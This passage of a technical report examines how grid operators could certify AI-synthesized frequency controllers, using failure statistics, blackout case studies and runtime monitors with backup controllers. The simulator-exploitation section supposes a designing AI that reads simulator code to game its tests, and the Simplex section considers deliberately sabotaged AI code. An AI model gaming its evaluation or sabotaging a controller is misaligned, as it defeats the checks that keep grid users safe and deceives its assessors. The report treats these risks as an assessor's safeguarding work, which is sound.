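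Every home has its own small neural network with eight inputs and 16 hidden units. The inputs are local data such as the time, the electricity price, the voltage and the battery's charge. The networks don't communicate once they are in use, so they have to learn during training how their combined actions affect the voltage.

GradMAP uses the power-flow equations to calculate how a small change in each home's power would change the voltages, and adjusts the networks accordingly, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good actions by trial and error without using the equations. GradMAP's calculation takes a lot of computation, so the method reuses each result for up to 80 updates and penalises large changes in the networks' outputs between calculations. A penalty on voltage violations grows for as long as they persist.

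Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 homes on a 123-node network, training on 12 months of data and testing on the following January. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation. On one test day, networks trained only on price pushed the voltage as much as 0.0362 per unit (3.6% of nominal) outside its limits. Training with a voltage penalty reduced the largest violation to 0.0095 per unit and raised the day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724. Over the whole month, the method cost about 12% less than leaving the batteries idle, holding rooms at a constant temperature and running the generators at full power.

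The remaining violation is small, but these controllers would still fail a specification that forbids any violation. The networks were tested on a month not used in training, but with the same power-flow equations. Zhou and colleagues did reduce one likely error by fitting battery efficiency to measurements, because real batteries waste more energy at low power than the usual constant-efficiency models predict.

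### Data centres as frequency reserve

SAGEflex's other output uses reinforcement learning to provide primary frequency response from AI data centres by limiting the power of their graphics processors (GPUs). Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield explain in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that this can be fast enough because a GPU can usually adopt a new power cap in less than a second, whereas pausing and restarting the training of a large language model can take more than a minute. The lowest cap that manufacturers recommend is usually about half of full power.

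Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC*, a page offering the method for licence, puts the response from a 1 GW data centre at 500 MW and the average computing delay at 0.08%. The delay is small because Britain's grid rarely needs the reserve. At 500 MW of response per gigawatt, covering the example grid's 1.8 GW loss would take 3.6 GW of data centres, or 12% of demand.

Zhou, in *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres*, shows one GPU, and then a group of 50, closely following a rapidly changing power signal. The controller updated the caps every 0.5 seconds, so a response could start up to half a second late. That delay is harmless at 150 GVA·s of inertia. On the windy night, with 60 GVA·s, a response that takes one second to build can start at most 0.57 seconds late, and waiting for the next update could take up nearly all of that time. The GPUs also followed a preset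 signal, whereas on a grid their response would change the frequency and therefore the signal.

In *GridPilot*, Constantinescu and Atienza (2026) timed a faster system on real hardware. The Nordic countries buy a reserve that must deliver its full power within 700 milliseconds of frequency falling below 49.7 Hz. The team sent an emergency trigger to a computer with three GPUs and measured how long the GPUs' power draw took to come within 5% of the new target. They ran 90 trials, 30 for each of three workloads, with random pauses between trials. The median time was about 97 milliseconds, and the slowest trial took 101.

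GridPilot uses a conventional feedback loop and a linear forecast, not a neural network. It is fast because a program of fewer than 400 lines reads the trigger, looks up the new power cap in a table and bypasses the rest of the software. Without the bypass, the median response time was similar, but the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds. These delays occurred because the Python software sometimes paused to free memory or load code. A model with a constant average delay would not have shown those pauses.

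The timing began when the trigger arrived, so it excludes the time needed to measure frequency and detect the fall. The measurements also cover only the GPUs' power, while European markets pay for the change at the site's meter. Cooling equipment does not slow down in proportion to the GPUs, and Constantinescu and Atienza corrected for that in a model.

Larger trials have so far produced slower responses. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) describes five days of tests in December 2025 on 96 GPUs in a working data centre. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a trial partner, reports that the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets and cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds of an emergency signal. The batteries that NESO pays for fast response react in about one second, although EPRI compares the cluster's speed with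 that of industrial batteries. The example grid reaches load shedding in four seconds, so a cut within 40 seconds is too slow for primary response, but it can relieve an overloaded line or an evening peak.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports similar results on a 130 kW cluster, about 1/14,000 the size of the loss on the example grid.

Hardware tests of learned frequency control are rarer. In *Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2025), a neural network on a small microcontroller adjusts three settings of an inverter that imitates a rotating generator, while a computer simulates the microgrid in real time. The network keeps adjusting itself during operation, so an assessor could not certify it in advance as a fixed controller. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a trained network to control frequency on a live public grid.

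### How many years without a failure

A successful trial is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose serious failures happen at random, λ times a year on average. The probability of seeing none in T years is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ, the trial must be long enough that a controller failing at rate λ would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. This requires λT to be at least 3.0, where T is the length of the trial. For a limit of one failure in 20 years, λ is 0.05 per year and T must be at least 60 years.

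Even a good controller could easily fail such a trial. A controller that fails once a century on average, a fifth of the permitted rate, has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 years without a failure. If it fails once, the trial has to last 95 years in total to support the same claim. Any significant change to the controller restarts the count, because the earlier results apply to a different controller.

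Sixty grids could provide the evidence in one year, but only if they face similar conditions and fail independently. Sixty batteries on one grid would not be a substitute, because a single disturbance reaches all of them.

Simulation saves time by skipping the hours between large losses. Suppose the example grid has two large losses a year and the controller can fail only during a large loss. A limit of one failure in 20 years then means one failure in 40 losses, and about 120 simulated losses without a failure are enough. The table also includes the British tolerance for a fall in frequency to 48.8 Hz, and the stricter target that follows if controller faults may cause only a tenth of such falls.

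| Limit on failures | Years needed with no failure | Years needed with one failure | Simulated losses needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 years | 60 | 95 | 120 |
| 1 in 270 years | 810 | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 2,700 years | 8,100 | 12,800 | 16,200 |

The detailed 39-node simulations by Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues took about 13 seconds each, so one computer could run 16,200 of them in under three days. The result would hold only if the simulator were accurate and the simulated losses occurred in realistic proportions.

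The same arithmetic applies to laboratory trials. GridPilot's 90 successes out of 90 are compatible with a failure probability of up to 3.3% per event. The trials also repeated one kind of event on one machine, so they provide little evidence about other conditions.

### Searching for the bad cases

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur in practice. To correct for this, it weights each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

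On the example grid, a battery response that needs one second to build can start at most 2.2 seconds late. If the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds, the chance that it exceeds 2.2 seconds is e^(−11), or about 1 in 60,000. Ordinary sampling needs about 6 million runs to estimate that chance to within about 10%. If the assessor instead draws delays from an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.2 seconds, more than a third of the runs end in failure, and each failure is given a tiny weight to correct for the changed distribution. About 1,500 runs then give the same precision.

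Both estimates rely on the assumed distribution. If the software also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of pausing for several seconds, the true probability of failure would be about 60 times higher, and neither method would reveal it. Importance sampling can also miss a separate kind of failure, such as one caused by nearly empty batteries, if the test distribution makes those conditions too rare.

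Adversarial search looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. An optimisation program, or another AI, chooses the size of the loss, its timing, the sensor errors and the delays to push frequency as low as possible. Within minutes it may find a combination that random sampling would almost never produce, and a single realistic failure is enough to reject the controller.

The assessor learns less if the search finds no failure, because the search may have got stuck or a failure may involve something it was not allowed to vary. The search also doesn't estimate the probability of failure, so it can't replace the 16,200 simulated losses. It may find faults in the simulator instead of the controller, so engineers have to repeat each suspicious case on a more detailed model or on hardware.

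### When a controller exploits the simulator's errors

During design, some controllers score well in a simulator because they are good, and others because the simulator's errors favour them. An optimiser that uses only the score can't distinguish the two. Sandia National Laboratories' *Resilience Enhancements through Deep Learning Yields* (2022) describes how optimisation techniques can similarly exploit prediction errors in machine-learned models for applications such as power grids.

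The effect can be large even when the simulator is quite accurate. Suppose a designer tries 1,000 controllers for the example grid, and every one would actually let frequency fall to 49.15 Hz, just below the limit of 49.2 Hz. The simulator's error for each controller is random, with a standard deviation of 0.03 Hz. On average, the best simulated result among the 1,000 is about 49.25 Hz. The designer submits that controller believing it clears the limit by 0.05 Hz, but it actually misses by 0.05 Hz.

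A second simulator with unrelated errors would probably reveal the mistake. The chosen controller has no advantage in the second simulator, so its expected score there is 49.15 Hz and its chance of passing is about 5%. But if both simulators leave out the same communication delay, the controller could pass both and still fail on the grid.

A truly independent check is therefore hard to arrange. Kamal and colleagues trained their microgrid controller on a reduced model and checked it on a full nonlinear simulation, which is much better than reusing the reduced model. But they derived the reduced model from the full one, so a wrong engine constant in the full model could affect both. An assessor would do better to have a separate team build the second model from measurements, using different software. Hardware tests are also valuable because real equipment does not share a simulator's simplifications.

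Withheld test cases can expose an agent that has merely memorised its training scenarios. The 10 secret scenarios in the first L2RPN competition could do this, but they could not expose an agent that exploited an error in the simulator, because the organisers used the same simulator for the final test. Ten scenarios are also so few that an agent could pass all of them and still fail up to 26% of the time.

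For an AI-synthesized controller, the assessor should keep the second simulator and the test cases where the designing AI can't read them. An AI with access to the simulator's code could find its errors directly, instead of by chance over thousands of runs.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad controller will pass. If each of 20 bad controllers has a 5% chance of passing the second simulator, the chance that at least one passes is more than 60%. The assessor should limit resubmissions and count every attempt when judging the result. Telling the designer which cases failed helps them fix the controller, but those cases then become part of the design process, so the next version should be tested on new ones.

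## What blackouts and AI use in control rooms show

Engineers can only write test cases for failures they have thought of, and real disturbances often include something they left out. Official investigators have reconstructed four such disturbances in detail. An assessor can ask whether a valid certificate for the frequency controller would have covered each one and, if not, whether the mistake was in the specification, the grid model or the disturbance set.

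None of the four events involved an AI-synthesized controller, so they can't show whether one would have done better or worse than existing controls. Investigators also report on the days when a grid fails, but not on the many days when the same wrong assumption did no harm, so the four events can reveal kinds of mistake but not how common each kind is.

### Great Britain, 2019: a loss that caused further losses

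On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line. Protection equipment cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, and the line returned to normal about 20 seconds later. A strike like this normally disconnects some small generators on local networks, according to the technical report by National Grid ESO, then the grid operator. This time the Hornsea offshore wind farm also cut its output by 737 MW, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station tripped, removing another 244 MW.

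With the small generators, the loss came to 1,131 MW. Frequency then fell so quickly that relays disconnected another 350 MW of small generation. Little Barford lost more output soon afterwards. National Grid ESO (2020) puts the final loss at 1,378 MW from the two large plants and about 500 MW from small ones. The operator was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* reports that load shedding had cut off 1.1 million customers within 80 seconds of the strike. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* notes that the official inquiries confirmed the operator's account of the main sequence of events.

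The swing equation explains the second step. With that day's inertia of 210 GVA·s, the planned loss of 1,000 MW would lower frequency by 0.12 Hz per second, and the actual loss of 1,131 MW would lower it by 0.135 Hz per second. Many of the relays were set to trip at 0.125 Hz per second, so the actual loss was just enough to trip them.

Without the loss of those 350 MW, the grid would probably have avoided load shedding. Suppose demand fell by 0.6 GW for each hertz, as on the example grid, and the reserve delivered its full 1,000 MW. The remaining shortfall of 878 MW would have taken frequency to about 48.5 Hz, below the load-shedding trigger of 48.8 Hz. Without the relay trips, frequency would have settled near 49.1 Hz. Once all that generation was lost, no control rule could have closed the gap, because the reserve had no more power to deliver.

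A certificate for a 1,000 MW loss would have been valid that day but of no use, because its disturbance set would have been too small. Choosing a larger number only partly solves this, because the relay trips were a consequence of falling frequency and so belong in the grid model. On the example grid, relays with the 2019 setting would trip after any loss above 750 MW, so the 1.8 GW loss would always lead to further loss of generation. An assessor could add the relays to the model or, more simply and more pessimistically, add all the generation they can disconnect to the disturbance set.

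If the example grid has two large losses a year and they are independent, one should follow another within a minute about once in 130,000 years. That estimate doesn't hold when one lightning strike can disturb both of the large plants, because their losses are then not independent. Before accepting a disturbance set made up of single losses, an assessor should ask which plants could fail for the same reason.

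### Virginia, 2026: a disturbance larger than any on record

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the largest sudden loss of load in the history of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. At 07:56 that morning, a conductor on a 230 kV line in Virginia pulled out of its connecting sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. Breakers cleared the fault within three cycles (50 milliseconds). They then reconnected the line several times, as designed, in case the fault had gone away, but the line short-circuited again each time.

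In response, data centres switched to their backup generators. Dominion Energy, the local utility, estimates that 2,970 MW of load disconnected at first. PJM explains that this loss raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total of about 3,800 MW. Frequency on the eastern grid rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM cut generation and brought its area control error back within the limit in nine minutes. BAL-001 allows 30 minutes, so the event did not breach that requirement.

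Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each removed about 1,500 MW. A disturbance set based on the worst event on record would therefore have been too small by a factor of about 2.5. The connected equipment was a better guide. Data centres in Loudoun County can draw up to about 4,250 MW, and those in neighbouring Prince William County about 2,190 MW. An assessor could add up all the load that might respond in the same way to the same voltage dip. The total grows with every new site, so the operator would have to recheck it regularly.

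The event also created a surplus of power, whereas the example grid's specification covers shortfalls. Suddenly losing 3.8 GW of load would raise the example grid's frequency by 0.63 Hz per second and take it past the British legal limit of 50.5 Hz in 0.8 seconds. PJM is much larger, and the load it lost was only 3.8% of its demand. If the example grid lost the same share, 1.1 GW, droop and the rise in demand would together hold frequency to about 50.3 Hz, provided the batteries had room to charge. A proof that covers surpluses therefore has to assume that the batteries are not full.

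This kind of load is difficult to model. In the 2024 event, according to a commentary in POWER Magazine, six faults occurred in succession, and about 1.26 of the 1.5 GW disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed disconnected for hours. To reproduce that, a model must account for earlier dips as well as the present voltage, and the data centres' owners control the settings that determine the response.

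Six days before the July event, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for data centres by the end of 2026. These will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must withstand without disconnecting, but NERC is expected to add that in 2027. PJM (2026) proposed its own connection requirements in September and, as Patel reports, took a proposal to FERC in November. Until such requirements take effect, an assessor can't assume that a data centre will stay connected through an ordinary fault.

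### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a failure of voltage

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose too high, unlike the events in Great Britain and Virginia, where frequency was relevant. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind on the European power system.

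Voltage had begun to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. Around midday, the French and Spanish operators damped oscillations, partly through measures that left transmission lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Soon after 12:32, generators began to disconnect.

| Time | Event | Generation lost so far in these trips (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW trips in Granada | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz | 1,082 |
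| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across five provinces | 2,010 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe | not given |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | not given |

Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. When a generator disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

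The three trips in the table add up to two-thirds of the 3,000 MW reference incident for continental Europe, so an assessor who looked only at lost power would have expected the grid to cope. Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps support frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

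A frequency certificate would have failed here for two reasons. Its specification would contain no voltage limit, and the swing equation does not include voltage. The assumption that the whole grid rotates as one mass also stopped holding when Iberia lost synchronism.

One of the causes is directly relevant to balancing. Many Spanish renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stays proportional to their output regardless of voltage. ENTSO-E found that when these plants change output quickly, voltage also changes quickly. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that absorbs reactive power takes in about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it generates. If a controller corrects a surplus by ordering such plants to cut 1,000 MW, they also absorb about 200 fewer megavars, which raises the voltage. Certification based on frequency alone would allow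 that command despite its effect on voltage.

Adding a voltage limit to the specification would not be enough, because many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the system. Spain also had equipment for absorbing reactive power, but staff switched it by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected at 12:32. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, so an assessor would need a model that includes several of them at once, with settings measured at the plants instead of copied from the requirements.

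### North America, 2003: alarms that stopped silently

A grid model also includes a list of the lines in service, and somebody has to notice when it is out of date. On 14 August 2003, nobody at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, noticed in time. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the company's alarm software stopped working at 14:14 and gave no sign of the failure.

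Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345 kV lines sagged into overgrown trees and tripped, although they were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load. The regional coordinator's network analysis was also not working for much of the afternoon, partly because it lacked the correct status of one line. Just before 16:06, a fourth major line overloaded and tripped. Within about seven minutes, the cascade had spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut power to about 50 million people.

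Balancing had almost nothing to do with the blackout. The company's automatic generation control stopped for two short periods when its servers failed, but investigators found no sign that this affected the outcome. Even a perfect balancing controller with a flawless certificate would not have prevented the blackout, because the assumption that failed was that people would know the state of the network and act on it.

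The software fault was especially dangerous because a screen without new alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm program has stopped. Any program that monitors a certificate's assumptions could fail in the same way, so it should also report regularly that it is still running.

This case also shows how little a long operating record can prove. General Electric, which supplied the alarm software, said in 2004 that customers had run it for more than three million hours (about 340 years) without triggering the fault. By the earlier formula for failure-free trials, that record could have shown with 95% confidence only that the fault would appear less than once in about 114 years of operation.

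### What AI does in control rooms now

Engineers are now trying AI for tasks such as handling alarms. In a March webinar, EPRI (2026) demonstrated aLLarMa, a program that lets control room staff ask about alarms in ordinary language. A language model interprets the question and explains the answer, while the grid data stay in a separate database. EPRI says this design eliminates hallucinations, or invented statements. It should at least make invented alarms less likely, but the model could still misread a question and leave out an important alarm. The public demonstration covers a single substation, and its latest version can suggest basic actions.

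CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from an international association of power engineers, gives a broader picture. Its working group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. The group then selected five applications on the basis of their maturity and the industry's interest:

- forecasting renewable output
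- assessing whether the grid would survive a fault
- managing alarms
- inspecting equipment from images
- relieving congested lines

The list does not include frequency control. The survey is nearly four years old and AI has changed a lot since then, but more recent accounts from operators describe similar uses.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the tools the Texas grid operator was using or developing in August 2025. Two of them forecast the charge in grid batteries and the demand of large flexible customers up to a week ahead. Each averages the predictions of seven conventional machine-learning models and adds a neural network for some kinds of extreme weather. ERCOT was also developing a program to find faulty input data that causes unusual market prices. Its existing rules had missed some of these errors for more than six months.

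These tools do not control anything, but they can still affect how an operator uses a certificate. A guarantee may hold only if the batteries have enough charge, and ERCOT suggests that machine learning could also correct its forecasts of inertia. If a forecast is too high, the operator might rely on a certificate in conditions it does not cover. An assessor should therefore ask where the operator gets the figures it compares with the certificate's limits.

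In its paper, ERCOT suggests that language models could in future recommend load shedding in an emergency, predict how long an outage will last and help set priorities for repairs. A general table lists frequency control as a possible industry use of reinforcement learning. ERCOT does not report using any technique for this, and says that adoption has been slow partly because AI decisions are hard to interpret.

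Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding more work of this kind through its Genesis Mission, which pays for AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. Managing operations could eventually include automatic control, while supporting operators leaves a person in charge. EPRI's prototype for grid studies, Raphson, takes the second approach by writing a plan for an engineer to approve before its AI agents run the simulations.

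### Why PJM dropped several projects

PJM is unusually open about AI projects it did not put into service. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecast of power flows between PJM and its neighbours that performed exceptionally well on some interfaces. PJM had planned to use the forecast but ended the project because the volunteers who built it had other jobs and nobody could maintain it.

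Maintenance matters because a model can get worse while its code stays the same. Walter and colleagues give the example of the pandemic, when PJM's average weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% between March and May 2020 and old patterns no longer applied. The grid can also drift outside the conditions that a fixed controller's certificate covers, so someone must be responsible for monitoring this for as long as the controller runs.

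Another project tried to use outage requests to predict when new transmission equipment would first be switched on. Companies wrote their requests differently, so the text needed a lot of preparation before a model could use it. PJM judged the process too complex to put into service and left the decision to people.

PJM's work on load shedding comes closest to emergency balancing. During a violent storm in 2022, PJM ordered a utility to disconnect customers to reduce the risk of a cascade. PJM's normal tools deal with one potential failure and one overloaded element at a time, but that day it had 16 transmission lines or other elements out of service and 10 potential failures to consider. Researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to disconnect to satisfy all the constraints together and uses machine learning to offer alternative sets of local circuits to disconnect.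 The method passed its tests, but participants in an internal discussion at PJM concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out.

That condition makes sense for a plan that staff have time to read. It can't apply in the first seconds after a 1.8 GW loss, so PJM's experience gives little guidance on how to accept a controller that acts without approval.

### Inventories and records

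Regulators do not necessarily know where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days and disclose their policies on it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission is concerned about hallucinations, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", among other risks. Known uses include predicting outages, analysing drone images of vegetation and finding spare capacity for large customers. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, mentioned customer service, inspections and early detection of faulty equipment.

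The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, the definition includes a trained battery controller, a droop rule written by AI, and perhaps conventional automatic generation control. The definition is broad, but applying it doesn't require deciding who wrote the rule, which is an awkward question in Europe. The New York Independent System Operator, which is separate from the utilities, balances the state's grid, so the utilities' lists may contain little information about system balancing.

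Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read", what it did or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but being unable to reconstruct these things would be a serious problem for any investigation after a blackout.

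A fixed controller makes much of this problem easier. If the operator saves the software version, the starting state and every input, an investigator can run the same program again and get the same commands. For a controller with ten inputs, each read 50 times a second and stored in eight bytes, the record takes up about 126 GB a year, which is easy to store. A rerun would show what a neural network did and how it would have responded to slightly different inputs, but it would not give a readable reason for each command, as explicit code could.

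### No AI-synthesized controller in charge of balancing

No grid operator appears to have given an AI-synthesized controller closed-loop control of system balancing. ERCOT and PJM describe using AI for forecasts, market checks and advice to staff, and NERC says in its 2024 white paper that people should have the final say. The tools EPRI presented in 2026 answer questions or run studies.

This absence is hard to confirm. Operators don't publish every detail of their control systems, and a supplier could have used AI to write part of a generation control program without telling its customers. An operator that wants to know would have to ask its suppliers how they produced the code.

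Good results from an advisory tool don't show how safe it would be without staff checking its recommendations. Suppose a tool gives a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 uses, and staff catch 95% of these. Bad outcomes will then occur once in 20,000 uses. If the same tool acted by itself, they would occur 20 times as often. To learn about autonomous use from an advisory tool, the operator would have to record the recommendations that staff rejected and work out what each would have done to the grid.

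## Monitors, backup controllers and the acceptance decision

The controller acts within seconds, too fast for staff to check its commands, but a simpler program can check them. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the grid and the main controller, and switches control to a simple backup before the main controller can do serious harm. The operator can then accept a main controller that nobody fully understands, as long as there is strong evidence that the monitor and the backup work.

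### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives its basic rule, which is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. In the Boeing 777, for example, the normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

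The monitor must check whether the system can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the states that meet the limits from the smaller set in which a controller can keep meeting them. On the example grid, 49.3 Hz is above the 49.2 Hz limit, but if frequency is falling at 0.3 Hz per second, it reaches the limit in a third of a second, before most batteries could stop the fall. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can take over there and keep the grid within its limits.

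Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the switching condition exactly. The monitor must switch to the backup if the main controller's next command could

- take the system past a limit at any time during the next control period, or
- leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period.

A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe. Either the next command leaves the system recoverable, or the backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The same argument applies to every later period.

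This proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody can interpret or code that an AI has deliberately sabotaged. But Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, and that the backup always runs on time. These conditions need their own evidence.

Damare and colleagues apply the condition using a barrier certificate h for the backup. The monitor predicts h one period ahead, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the backup if the result is not positive. It also switches if any variable is too close to the edge of the range in which that error bound holds.

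The team tested this on a simulated microgrid, with a neural network controlling the voltage of a solar inverter and a droop controller as backup. The network reached the target voltage about 30% faster than the droop controller, and the monitor never intervened in those runs. When the team substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched to the backup about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed its limit. A monitor can therefore keep the system safe without switching much earlier than necessary, at least when the model is as accurate as it was here.

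Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA calls for certifying the three parts together for robustness and performance as well as safety. This still requires a proof about the main controller, though a weaker one. The main controller could keep the frequency oscillating without ever leaving the recoverable states, so the operator needs either a proof that it is stable or a monitor that also detects lasting oscillations.

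The quality of the main controller matters for another reason if the monitor looks only one step ahead. Avoiding an overload at the next step does not guarantee that a safe action will be available at the one after. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added such a monitor to learned controllers that switch lines and adjust generators. It simulates each action and rejects any that would overload a line at the next step. In runs of up to 200 steps on a small simulated grid, the learned controller lasted 164 steps on average without the monitor and 188 with it. Random actions with a monitor lasted only 102. Malik describes the protection as independent of the controller's quality, but these results suggest otherwise.

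### The time budget

If the example grid loses 1.8 GW and the main controller does nothing, the backup, a short program, estimates the missing power from how fast frequency is falling and orders that much from the batteries. The time it has to act depends on inertia, which is normally 150 GVA·s but 60 GVA·s on the windy night.

A reasonable time budget allows 0.1 seconds, or five cycles, to measure the fall and another 0.1 seconds to confirm it and hand over. The computation can be much faster. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a monitor for a mobile robot that decided in 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The budget has to use the worst case, which here is about 150 times the average.

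The batteries then have to act. NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)* requires a battery providing Dynamic Containment to start responding within 0.5 seconds and reach full power within 1 second. A battery that uses all of this time supplies nothing for 0.5 seconds and then ramps up over the next 0.5 seconds. The ramp reduces the energy delivered by as much as 0.25 seconds without any response would, so the battery's delay counts as 0.75 seconds.

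| Seconds | To 48.8 Hz, normal inertia | To 48.8 Hz, windy night | To 49.2 Hz, normal inertia | To 49.2 Hz, windy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available with no response | 4.00 | 1.60 | 2.67 | 1.07 |
| Measurement | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Decision | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Actuation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Left over | 3.05 | 0.65 | 1.72 | 0.12 |

The backup avoids load shedding in both conditions, but on the windy night it has almost no time to spare before the 49.2 Hz limit. If frequency starts at 49.85 Hz instead of 50, the backup is 0.08 seconds too late.

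The main controller could also make matters worse, for example by charging the batteries when it should discharge them. Let A be the number of gigawatts by which it could wrongly cut battery output before the backup takes over. It may keep control only while

(f − 49.2) × 2E / 50 > (1.8 + A) × 0.95

The left side is the energy in gigajoules that the rotors can release before frequency reaches 49.2 Hz. The right side is the largest energy shortfall that can build up before the backup takes full effect, assuming the batteries can reverse the wrong command just as quickly. The table gives the lowest frequency at which the main controller may stay in charge.

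| Inertia (GVA·s) | A = 0.2 GW | A = 0.9 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 49.52 Hz | 49.63 Hz |
| 102 | 49.67 Hz | 49.83 Hz |
| 60 | 49.99 Hz | 50.27 Hz |

At 102 GVA·s, the British minimum, a main controller with 0.9 GW of authority would rarely have to hand over to the backup, because British frequency is above 49.85 Hz more than 99% of the time. On the windy night, the main controller could almost never be in charge. The disturbance set allows only one loss, so once it has occurred, the monitor replaces the 1.8 GW with the remaining shortfall. Otherwise, the monitor would switch to the backup during nearly every large loss, when a better controller is most valuable.

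A faster backup would give the main controller more freedom. If the backup ran inside each battery's own electronics and cut the total delay from 0.95 to 0.4 seconds, the windy-night threshold for 0.2 GW of authority would drop from 49.99 to 49.53 Hz. Jäger and colleagues let the monitor choose among several backups, each with a precomputed set of states from which it can recover. The operator could use one backup for high inertia and another for low.

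The backup also needs enough power and energy. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets its switching threshold so that the backup takes over while its maximum output is still enough. Dynamic Containment must last 15 minutes, so covering the 1.8 GW loss takes 450 MWh of stored energy. The monitor has to prevent the main controller from using up that energy.

### Why a person cannot be the backup

If a person took two seconds to notice the fall in frequency, understand it and press a button, instead of the 0.2 seconds allowed for measurement and decision, the total response time would be 2.75 seconds. That is too slow to keep the frequency above the 49.2 Hz limit, even at normal inertia. On the windy night, load shedding would already have begun. Someone who has watched a steady screen for months would probably take longer than two seconds.

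Nuclear designers allow people far more time to act. According to *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a safety system should not depend on operator action within about 30 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which an F-16 student pilot fainted and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover, and at the third call the automatic system pulled the aircraft up.

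Staff can still have the final say that NERC recommends, by setting the main controller's limits beforehand and deciding after a handover whether to give control back.

### False alarms and repeated switching

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes about 315 million checks a year. If one check in a million is a false alarm, the monitor hands control to the backup controller almost once a day without need. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off the F-16's collision avoidance system. Its developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

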